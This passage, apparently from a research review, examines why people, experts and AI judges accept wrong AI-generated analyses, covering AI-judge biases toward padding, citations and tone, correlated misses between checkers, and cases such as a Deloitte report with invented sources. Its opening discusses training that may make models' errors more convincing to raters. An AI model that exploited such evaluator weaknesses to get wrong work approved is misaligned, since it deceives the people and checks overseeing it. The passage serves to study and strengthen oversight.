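The questions should resemble the clinic and coaching decisions. Each should have evidence long enough that checking it takes effort, and a rule that determines the right answer. The model must always receive the full evidence. The researcher would repeat each training run at least three times, because a single run may produce an unusually persuasive model by chance. With a model as small as the one in the critique, nine runs would take about 27 days on similar hardware.

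She would save copies of each model throughout training, because the results from Kenton and colleagues suggest that testing an early copy and a late one could lead to opposite conclusions. New evaluators, who had not taken part in the ratings, would then judge answers from the original model and the trained copies without knowing which was which. Half would have three minutes and half would have no time limit. All would see correct answers too, and mark any step they thought was wrong.

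To measure how convincing the errors are, she should compare only questions on which both versions reach the same wrong conclusion, as Wen and colleagues did. Detecting a rise in false acceptance from 45% to 55% takes about 660 judgements per version under the assumptions used earlier, and more if the effect varies between questions or training runs.

She should also report accepted wrong answers as a share of all answers, because training can make errors both rarer and more convincing. Suppose accuracy rises from 49% to 72%, as in the critique's rerun, while the share of wrong answers that people accept rises from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original study. People would accept wrong answers to 20% of all questions, down from 24%. Most users would be better off, but someone whose job is to catch the remaining errors would find it harder.

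If false acceptance rises even when raters have the sources and enough time, ordinary training teaches models to convince. If it rises only when raters lack the sources, developers can prevent much of the problem by giving raters what they need to check an answer. A similar rise in the models trained on true correctness would suggest a cause other than the raters' mistakes. Perhaps a more capable model writes better arguments even when it is wrong.

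## Expert reviewers and AI models as evaluators

Most of the people in these experiments were students, freelancers or crowd workers. Institutions that need to catch mistakes before acting on an analysis rely on experts and, increasingly, on AI models, which are much cheaper. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, paid experts $50 for each review of a short research paper, and a review took 53 minutes on average. A current language model can compare two answers for less than a cent. A cue that misleads lay readers may have no effect on experts or models, or it may affect them more.

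### Two predictions about experts

Knowing a subject should help people find errors. Someone who plans clinic appointments for a living would probably spot the impossible saving in the clinic analysis. But Maynard speculates that experts may check less, because they trust themselves to spot mistakes or have grown used to relying on AI.

Both predictions can be true of the same person. Suppose an expert checks only half of the analyses she receives and finds 90% of the errors in those. She catches 45% of all errors, fewer than a novice who checks every analysis and finds half of the errors. A study therefore has to record separately whether experts check and what they find when they do.

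Evidence for the second prediction is thin. Danry and colleagues' result for knowledgeable readers offers some support, but it relies on self-ratings. The three studies below tested researchers in their own field but did not compare heavy users of AI with light ones, so they mainly bear on the first prediction.

### Research ideas before and after the work

Si and colleagues found in an earlier study that experts rated AI-generated research ideas as more novel than ideas from human experts. They then tested how those ideas turned out. They randomly assigned 43 researchers one idea each, 24 from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 from people. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out their idea and wrote a short paper about it. Another 58 experts, who didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the results. The table gives average scores out of 10.

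| | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores, but with so few ideas the difference was not statistically significant. The study therefore shows that experts had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but not that the AI ideas were worse.

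Reviewers of the original proposals often assumed that the method would work, partly because they had no results to look at. But they also overlooked weaknesses that can be seen in a proposal, such as heavy computing requirements or the lack of a comparison with existing methods.

Two other explanations for the larger drop in the AI ideas' scores seem less likely. The researchers spent less time on the AI ideas (94 hours, compared with 113 for the human ideas), but reviewers rated the quality of the code and its faithfulness to the idea about equally for both groups. For six AI ideas, the researchers also replaced a planned evaluation by human participants with an automatic one to save time and money. The AI ideas' scores still fell more than the human ideas' scores when Si and colleagues left these six out.

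Maynard's hypothesis would predict these results if a model can make a weak idea look promising. However, Si and colleagues did not vary how the proposals were written, so the ideas themselves could be the cause. A model may propose ambitious studies that sound exciting but are hard to carry out.

### Looking for copied ideas

Experts' findings also depend on what they look for. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to assume that AI-generated research documents were plagiarised and to search for the sources. The 50 documents were 36 new proposals made with the software from the earlier study, four examples published by that study's researchers, and ten papers from another system, The AI Scientist. The experts rated each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a direct copy of the method in one or two papers).

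The expert reviewers gave 18 documents a 4 or 5, the scores for taking much or all of the method from other papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to those papers' authors, who confirmed 12 cases, or 24% of all the documents. They couldn't reach some of the other authors.

One of the confirmed copies was among the four published examples. It followed a 2023 paper step by step but used new terms, such as "resonance graph" for what the paper called a "weighted adjacency matrix". Expert reviewers in the earlier study had not noticed the copying. Gupta and Pruthi suggest they missed it because they were judging novelty and feasibility and had no reason to look for a source.

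The instructions could plausibly explain the difference between the two groups of experts, but the groups also differed in other ways, and the instructions weren't assigned at random. Experts told to presume copying may also see it where there is none. Source authors lowered four ratings by two points or more, and the confirmed figures account for this. The study had no human-written proposals for comparison, so it doesn't show whether people borrow less.

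A better test would give experts a mixture of copied and original proposals and tell a random half of the experts to look for copying. If the instruction led those experts to report more copying in both kinds of proposal, it would have changed only their criterion. If the increase was mainly in the copied proposals, the instruction would have improved their sensitivity.

### Reviewers who had already studied the question

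In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed what the agents wrote. They knew the questions unusually well, having worked on them for months.

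The agents had reviewed the literature, run hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every result, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. One agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". The conclusion could be unsupported even if every experiment was sound, and a reader who knew less about the possible signals might not notice.

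The study is weaker evidence about whether polished prose hides faults. Both reviewers complained that the papers were dense and hard to follow, so the writing didn't hide the faults. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Because both papers were bad, the study can't show whether these reviewers would have accepted a good one.

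The same problem affects the AI reviews the agents obtained as they worked. A copy of the model that was given only the finished paper never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections the human experts later made. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that it might have rejected any paper. An outside AI reviewing tool did recommend accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight.

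### How an AI model judges text

Researchers call a language model that evaluates text an *AI judge*. They may ask it to score an answer from 1 to 10, check it against a list of requirements, or pick the better of two answers. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, used the last method. They gave the judge six criteria, including accuracy and helpfulness, and told it to ignore the order and length of the answers. The question and the two answers followed. The judge wrote a short explanation ending in "A" or "B", and software recorded the letter.

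Developers often test an AI judge by comparing its scores with people's, but high agreement can be misleading. In *EuroExec* (2026), a test of business decisions, scores from DeepSeek v4-Pro correlated better with human scores than the human evaluators' scores did with one another. Yet DeepSeek overrated the best models and underrated the worst. Correlation measures only whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so it can be high even when one or both sets are wrong. An AI judge can also agree with human raters because it overlooks the same errors.

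To measure bias, Lukassen and colleagues took pairs in which one answer was known to be better, changed something that shouldn't matter, and counted how often the verdict changed. Judges sometimes change their verdict when they see the same text twice, so they also sent each original pair twice. If a judge changes 4 verdicts in 100 on a repeat and 34 in 100 after a change of tone, the change of tone accounts for about 30 of the 34.

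### Padding, citations and tone

The table shows, in percentage points, how much each change raised or lowered the share of verdicts favoring the altered answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model and the other five date from 2026. The citations were invented, and the tone was cheerful, sad, angry or fearful.

| Judge | Padding on worse answer | Padding on better answer | Citation on worse answer | Citation on better answer | Emotional tone on better answer |
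|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +13 | +9 | +12 | +6 | −16 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −4 | −19 | −36 | −32 | −77 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −1 | −12 | −19 | −36 | −55 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −2 | −11 | −14 | −39 | −60 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1 | −10 | −22 | −38 | −70 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −1 | −18 | −22 | −36 | −68 |

Padding and citations made the old judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, more likely to choose an answer and the new judges less likely to. The new judges chose the worse answer only about 3% of the time before it was padded, so padding could hardly lower that rate. A preference for padding would still have raised it, as it did for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

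A judge biased against citations scores higher when the worse answer has the citation and lower when the better answer has it. The typical 2026 judge chose the better answer 67% of the time when neither answer had a citation, 89% when the worse answer had one, and 31% when the better answer had one. A test that added citations only to worse answers would have made this bias look like good judgement.

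The judges may have been sensible to dislike these citations. One attributed a remark about birds leaving the nest to Nelson Mandela, in support of an answer about the stages of a bird's life. Lukassen and colleagues say that only a test with real citations could show whether the judges are wrong to dislike them. The emotional rewrites may also have made the answers less clear, which would be a fair reason to prefer the other answer.

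Claims about other people's opinions had less effect. When told in the instructions that 60–90% of people preferred the worse answer, the 2026 judges chose it 1 to 9 percentage points more often.

These results don't measure how often judges accept wrong answers. In the tests of padding and tone, both answers reached the right result, and the better one was just clearer. The test that came closest kept the better answer's conclusion but replaced its reasoning with nonsense. The 2026 judges failed to react in only 2 to 10 cases in 100, beyond what chance would produce. But the nonsense was obvious, and one example calculated a price from unicorn horns. A judge that notices this might still miss the error in a clinic analysis that takes a quarter of the wrong total.

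AI judges may also interpret the same word differently from people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that AI judges' ratings of verbosity correlated with text length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human raters. People seem to distinguish long answers from wordy ones more than AI judges do.

### Formatting and the judge's own style

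*Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024) found that rich formatting and fake references swayed both AI and human judges. Lukassen and colleagues cite this paper but did not test formatting themselves. The response to fake references has since reversed, so the older result on formatting is a poor guide to current judges.

They also did not test whether judges favour their own writing, which is harder to measure than a response to padding. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) explains that a judge may prefer its own text because that text really is better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes research that controls for this by using tasks with checkable answers or by adjusting for each text's quality.

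Having two models judge the same texts helps distinguish a more convincing style from a judge's preference for its own style. Suppose models A and B each rewrite a set of wrong analyses without changing the claims. If both models accept 60% of A's versions and 50% of B's, A's style is more convincing to both. If each accepts 60% of its own versions and 50% of the other's, each favours its own style.

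A judge can also favour a related model without recognising its style, because the two make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used models' answers to grade other models. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a judge from the GPT family might therefore approve clinical text that contains errors typical of GPT models.

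### When two checkers miss the same errors

An office might ask both a manager and an AI judge to check every analysis. Suppose each misses 30% of the errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the errors. If they miss exactly the same ones, both miss 30%, and the second check adds nothing. For a miss rate m and a correlation r between the two checkers' misses, the share that both miss is:

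m² + r × m × (1 − m)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this correlation among ten AI judges and found an average of 0.21. It was higher among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average of 0.39. Two checkers who each miss 30% of errors would both miss about 13% of errors at a correlation of 0.21, and about 17% at 0.39.

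Adding judges therefore helps less than it would if their errors were independent. If k judges have an average error correlation of r, they provide about as much information as k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r] independent judges. The formula gives about 3.5 for the ten judges and 2.2 for the nine. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

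Checkers' misses can be correlated because some errors are harder to find, even if no shared cue misled them. Suppose each checker misses 10% of the easy errors and 50% of the hard ones, and half the errors are hard. Two checkers who work independently on every error will both miss (1% + 25%) ÷ 2 = 13% of them. The correlation is then about 0.19, close to what Hossain and colleagues found. A mistake in the answer key would also make every judge look wrong together. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of another type of AI judge, and it lists disagreement between human raters as one possible cause.

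Lukassen and colleagues provide better evidence of a shared response to a cue, because they changed the cue themselves. On pairs where adding a citation to the better answer changed one 2026 judge's verdict, it also changed a second judge's verdict 60% of the time, compared with 23% on pairs where the first judge's verdict stayed the same. Some of this overlap may still come from pairs whose answers were almost equally good.

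All these figures compare AI with AI. Another reason people and AI judges could miss the same flaws is that developers train some judges on human ratings. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) says that such judges inherit the raters' biases. However, *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI reviews of papers focus on technical validity and give novelty less attention than expert reviews do. An expert and an AI judge with different weaknesses would catch more together than two experts.

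A cue that affects both checkers is especially harmful. If polished writing raises each checker's miss rate from 30% to 40%, the share of errors that both miss rises from 9% to 16%, even if their misses are independent. The office may also mistake their agreement for confirmation.

### The same texts for lay readers, experts and AI judges

*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) notes that nobody had yet comprehensively compared human and AI judgement. Studies of single cues are hard to combine because their materials differ. Steyvers and colleagues showed people long explanations that could contain extra reasons, and Ding and colleagues showed people citations that led to real web pages. The studies of AI judges used invented citations and padding that was meant to add nothing.

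A researcher could settle this by giving the same matched pairs of analyses to lay readers, clinic managers and AI judges from several companies. Each pair would differ in one cue, such as padding, layout, real citations or which model worded the analysis. Every evaluator would have the same source documents, judge one analysis at a time and mark any step that seems wrong. The researcher would log which documents people open and ask the managers how often they use AI, to find out whether heavy users check less.

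The earlier estimate of 166 readers for a 10-point effect applies to each group of people. Detecting a 10-point difference between the effect on managers and the effect on lay readers takes twice as many, about 330 in each group.

For AI judges, the number of texts matters more. A judge can evaluate both versions of a text in separate conversations without remembering the first, but asking it about the same text 100 times mostly produces the same verdict. If a cue makes a judge accept an extra 10% of the wrong analyses and never makes it reject one it would otherwise accept, the researcher needs about 70 wrong analyses for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

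For each cue and each group, she would report the change in acceptance of wrong and of correct analyses, with d′ and c. She would also report how often a manager and an AI judge miss the same error, with and without the cue. If citations lead managers to accept more wrong analyses but AI judges to accept fewer, an AI judge could catch some of the errors that managers miss because of citations. If a finished layout leads all three groups to accept more wrong analyses, an office that wants a second check should convert the analysis to plain text before that check.

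## Tracing an accepted error to its cause

An office where a manager and an AI judge both check every analysis will still approve some wrong ones. When one is discovered, an investigator has to work backwards from that single document and its approval to explain how the error got through. The experiments described so far start instead with a suspected cue and test it on many texts.

### Reconstructing the approval

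Suppose a clinic manager approved the polished analysis predicting that a reminder service would prevent 1,000 missed appointments, and the clinic bought the service. The investigator first collects the exact version the manager approved, including its layout, attachments and covering message, and records when she received and approved it. A message such as "finance has checked this" could have influenced her more than anything in the analysis.

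A signature doesn't show that anyone evaluated the text. In 2025 two US federal judges withdrew rulings that contained AI-generated errors, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that both judges had signed them. But ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reports that one of the rulings was an early draft that had skipped the standard review. The skipped review is enough to explain why nobody caught the errors in that ruling, whether or not its prose was persuasive.

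Next, the investigator finds the first step where the analysis goes wrong and lists what a reader would need to notice the error. In the clinic analysis, that step is taking a quarter of all 4,000 appointments, and a reader needs only the text to notice the error.

The investigator then tests whether the manager could have found the error in the time available. If the manager approved the analysis after 15 minutes, the investigator gives people with similar knowledge the same document for 15 minutes. She tells half of them that it contains a mistake and asks the other half only for a decision. Everyone marks any step they think is wrong. If 80% of the warned readers find the mistake and 35% of the others do, most people like the manager can find it, but many don't look hard enough unless warned. If only 20% of the warned readers find it, the mistake is hard to find, and telling managers to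 be more careful would achieve little.

Version histories, comments, search histories and file logs may show what the manager herself did, such as opening the trial report or asking whether the £15,000 included tax. The tax question would show that she was checking the cost, but perhaps not the saving. An empty record is harder to interpret, because she may have worked on paper or phoned a colleague.

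### Removing one cue at a time

If the manager had the time and knowledge to find the mistake, a cue may have discouraged her from checking. To test this, the investigator shows new evaluators either the original or a version without one suspected cue, prepared as carefully as any matched pair. In this case, the investigator suspects the polished prose and the citations, and gives each of four versions to 100 readers. The table shows how many accept the wrong analysis.

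| | With citations | Without citations |
|---|---|---|
| Polished | 60 | 48 |
| Plain | 50 | 30 |

The apparent effect of polish depends on whether she has also removed the citations. Removing polish lowers acceptance by 10 points when the citations are still there (60 to 50) and by 18 when they are gone (48 to 30). Removing the citations lowers it by 12 points when the polish is still there (60 to 48) and by 20 when it is gone (50 to 30). Averaging each cue's effect over the two possible orders of removal, which game theorists call the Shapley value, gives 14 points for polish and 16 for citations. These add up to the full drop of 30. If she had tested each cue only by removing it from the original, she would have explained just 22 of the 30 points (10 + 12).

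The 8-point gap between 10 and 18 is the *interaction* between the cues. It suggests that each cue partly makes up for the loss of the other, as it would if some readers need only one reason to feel reassured. But its standard error is:

√[(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.48 × 0.52 + 0.30 × 0.70) ÷ 100] ≈ 0.097

That is nearly 10 points, so the data are compatible with no interaction. Detecting an interaction of this size with 80% probability would take about 1,160 readers per version. The two average effects are more precise, at about 10 points either way, so each cue probably had some effect. The investigator can't say which cue mattered more, because the 2-point difference between their effects is uncertain by about 14 points.

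She should also show other readers the same four versions with the mistake corrected, to find out whether polish made this mistake harder to detect or only lowered readers' criterion for accepting a text.

One document is enough here because the investigator doesn't need to generalise to other analyses, but several editors should each write a plain version of that document.

Even a very large experiment would leave doubt about why the manager herself accepted the mistake. Of every 100 readers, 60 accept the original and 30 accept the version with neither cue. If the cues never made anyone reject the mistake, half of those who accepted the original would have rejected it without them. So if the manager resembles these readers, there is about a 50% chance that the two cues caused her to accept the mistake, and about the same chance that she would have accepted it in plain, unsourced prose.

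### Invented sources in an Australian government report

In December 2024, Australia's employment department, DEWR, commissioned the consultancy Deloitte to review the system that enforces the conditions on jobseekers' benefits. The final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited research that did not exist and attributed a quotation to a court judgment that did not contain it. Paoli (2025) reports that the report cost $290,000 and that Deloitte agreed to refund part of the money.

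Emails that the department later released show that someone was opening the links in the report's footnotes. On 1 July, three days before the delivery date, an official sent Deloitte a list of "formatting issues" that included broken links in 11 footnotes. But in the final report, the footnotes for the invented works had no links, so checking links would not have caught them.

Identifying the nonexistent works meant searching for each title. After a journalist's enquiry, the department checked all 141 footnotes this way and marked some works as nonexistent or impossible to locate. Assuming a rough three minutes a footnote, the check takes about seven hours. One person could have done it before 4 July if anyone had assigned it.

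Even a dedicated check caught errors inconsistently. Five footnotes cited an ombudsman's report as No. 3 of 2017 instead of No. 2. The department's checkers caught the wrong number in three of them and marked the other two as accurate. They also passed a footnote whose web address ended with three copies of the department's own domain name, each followed by "+2". The extra text was probably left over from copying a chatbot's source labels.

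A welfare academic had noticed the invented works and told the journalist. The report cited one of them, a book, in six footnotes, and its supposed author confirmed that she had never written it. The academic's discovery is weak evidence for Maynard's suggestion that knowledge of a narrow field protects readers, because nobody knows how many other specialists read the report and noticed nothing.

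The public record suggests that an incomplete check was a cause. Deloitte told Australia's Department of Finance that its staff had used AI at the end of the project to complete citations and to shorten a summary of the court case, and that their review had missed some of the resulting errors. The employment department (DEWR) had agreed to AI use only for analysing computer code. In a letter to Deloitte, DEWR noted that the firm had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use. So the officials probably had no special reason to suspect invented sources.

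It is unclear whether any cue reassured the officials. Deloitte's name, the number of footnotes or their legal style could each have made checking seem unnecessary, but the emails would look the same if the officials had regarded references as Deloitte's job. It is also unclear whether they accepted any wrong advice. The report was wrong about its sources, but Deloitte maintains that the findings and recommendations stand. A researcher could test the cues by showing officials in another country versions of the report with and without Deloitte's name, and with and without footnotes, and recording whether they look anything up.

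### A football match that never took place

In a British case, the error seems more likely to have been accepted because it agreed with what the evaluator already believed. West Midlands Police assessed the risk of Aston Villa's home match against Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025, and the authorities barred Maccabi's supporters. The assessment mentioned a match that had never taken place. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports that the chief constable admitted in January 2026 that the error came from Microsoft's Copilot.

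The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, gave its view of the assessment in a letter to the home secretary, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026). According to extracts quoted by Campaign Against Antisemitism (2026), the chief inspector concluded that confirmation bias about the behaviour of Maccabi supporters "played a part" in the option the force preferred. He also found that the force had overstated the supporters' part in disorder at a different match that did take place, about which the force had consulted the Dutch police.

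The force exaggerated evidence about the real match in the same direction as the false claim, so its existing opinion could have led it to accept that claim from either Copilot or a colleague. But the inspector's conclusion is about how the force reached its preferred option, and doesn't establish why a particular officer believed Copilot or whether that officer tried to confirm the match. Copilot's answer may also have looked authoritative, or the officer may have been in a hurry.

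An experiment could separate these explanations. Officers would first be randomly assigned to read either a favourable or an unfavourable true report about a group of supporters. They would then prepare an assessment from a file that includes two invented matches, one with trouble and one peaceful. Half the files would present the matches as a chatbot's answer and half as a colleague's note. If officers accept errors because they agree with them, they should look up the match that contradicts their opinion more often than the one that supports it.

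### Why later accounts are weak evidence

Asking somebody why they accepted an error may not reveal the cause. The manager never saw the analysis without its polish, so she has nothing to compare her reaction with. People can also be wrong about what influenced them, like the participants in the experiment by Wang and colleagues who underrated the AI summaries. Once the manager knows about the mistake, she may remember doubts she didn't have, or decide that the error was impossible to spot.

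Organisations have contracts and reputations to protect as well. Deloitte's explanation changed over less than two months:

| Date in 2025 | Deloitte's explanation |
|---|---|
| 22 August | The errors are limited to the footnotes and reference list. |
| 2 September | AI tools produced inaccurate citations, and a review missed some of them. |
| 26 September | The summary of the court case in the body of the report also contained errors. |
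| 14 October | Staff did not follow the appropriate review and oversight processes. |

The September letter describes a check that missed errors, while Deloitte (2025) said in its October apology that the proper checks did not take place. Both may be true, if staff did a quick review in place of the required one. But the two accounts suggest different remedies. The firm needs a better method if a proper review missed the errors, but needs to enforce its existing method if staff skipped that review. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) went through another round of corrections in February 2026.

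The police account changed more sharply. According to the Commons debate reproduced by Westminster Brief, the chief constable told a parliamentary committee that the force did not use AI to prepare its intelligence reports, and one of his officers later contradicted him. He may have believed what he said, since senior people often have to rely on others to tell them how a document was produced.

The evaluator's account is still useful for finding records. The investigator should ask for it early, if possible before the evaluator learns what the error was, and ask what she did rather than why she agreed. A file log can confirm a statement like "I opened the trial report", whereas "The citations reassured me" is a possible explanation that has to be tested on fresh readers.

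### Failures that nobody mentions in conversation logs

Public cases are a biased sample of accepted errors. Invented sources are easy to discover because anyone can search for a title. For example, South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy over apparently AI-generated references (Reuters, *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources*, 2026). Outsiders can't find a confusion of two percentages, like the one in the fraud-screening analysis, by looking something up. Logs of ordinary chatbot conversations avoid this bias because they include conversations that nobody complained about.

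For *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) sampled about 27,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from May 2023 to July 2025. AI models rated the user's skill with AI in each conversation, on a four-level scale adapted from Anthropic's conversation study, and labelled any signs that the chatbot had failed. A failure was "visible" if the user's behaviour showed it, for example through a correction, and "invisible" if the conversation seemed to go well. The main results exclude two large groups of unusual, near-identical conversations. The last row of the table is the product of the first two.

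| | Least skilled users | Most skilled users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 24% | 64% |
| Share of those failures that went unremarked | 85.6% | 22.1% |
| Conversations with an unremarked failure | 21% | 14% |

In the second row, skilled users appear far better at noticing failures. But they also had many more failures, so the gap is only about 7 points as a share of all conversations. Even that gap depends on how one counts "mixed" failures, which were partly visible and partly not. If these count as unremarked, the figures become 21% for the least skilled users and 26% for the most skilled.

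Skilled users had more failures partly because they gave the AI harder tasks. Their tasks averaged 3.1 on a five-point scale of complexity, compared with 1.5 for the least skilled. Failures are also easier to detect in a log when the user objects, so the AI models that labelled the logs may have missed more of the failures that less skilled users let pass.

The comparison is also partly circular, because the models judged skill from the same conversations. They counted questioning the chatbot as a sign of skill and passive acceptance as a sign of lacking it, so a user who objects to a bad answer both makes the failure visible and raises her skill rating. Potts and Sudhof found that skill still predicted both success and visible failure after they adjusted for complexity, conversation length and the number of skilled behaviours. But that analysis used the same skill rating, so the circularity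 remains. Removing it would require a separate test of skill, taken before the conversations.

Users who don't remark on a failure also haven't necessarily accepted a false answer. The study's "confidence trap" category comes close to false acceptance, since it covers users who accept incorrect information that the chatbot states with certainty. But the category most characteristic of the least skilled users was the "walkaway", in which the user leaves without getting what she needed and without complaining. She may have believed the answer, or she may have seen that it was useless and gone elsewhere.

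For investigating a single case, a log is still the best record of what the evaluator saw, what she asked and how quickly she moved on. To measure how often users accept wrong answers, a chatbot provider could select conversations in which independent checkers have found an error. The next day, before revealing the error, it could ask those users whether they believed the answer and what they did with it.
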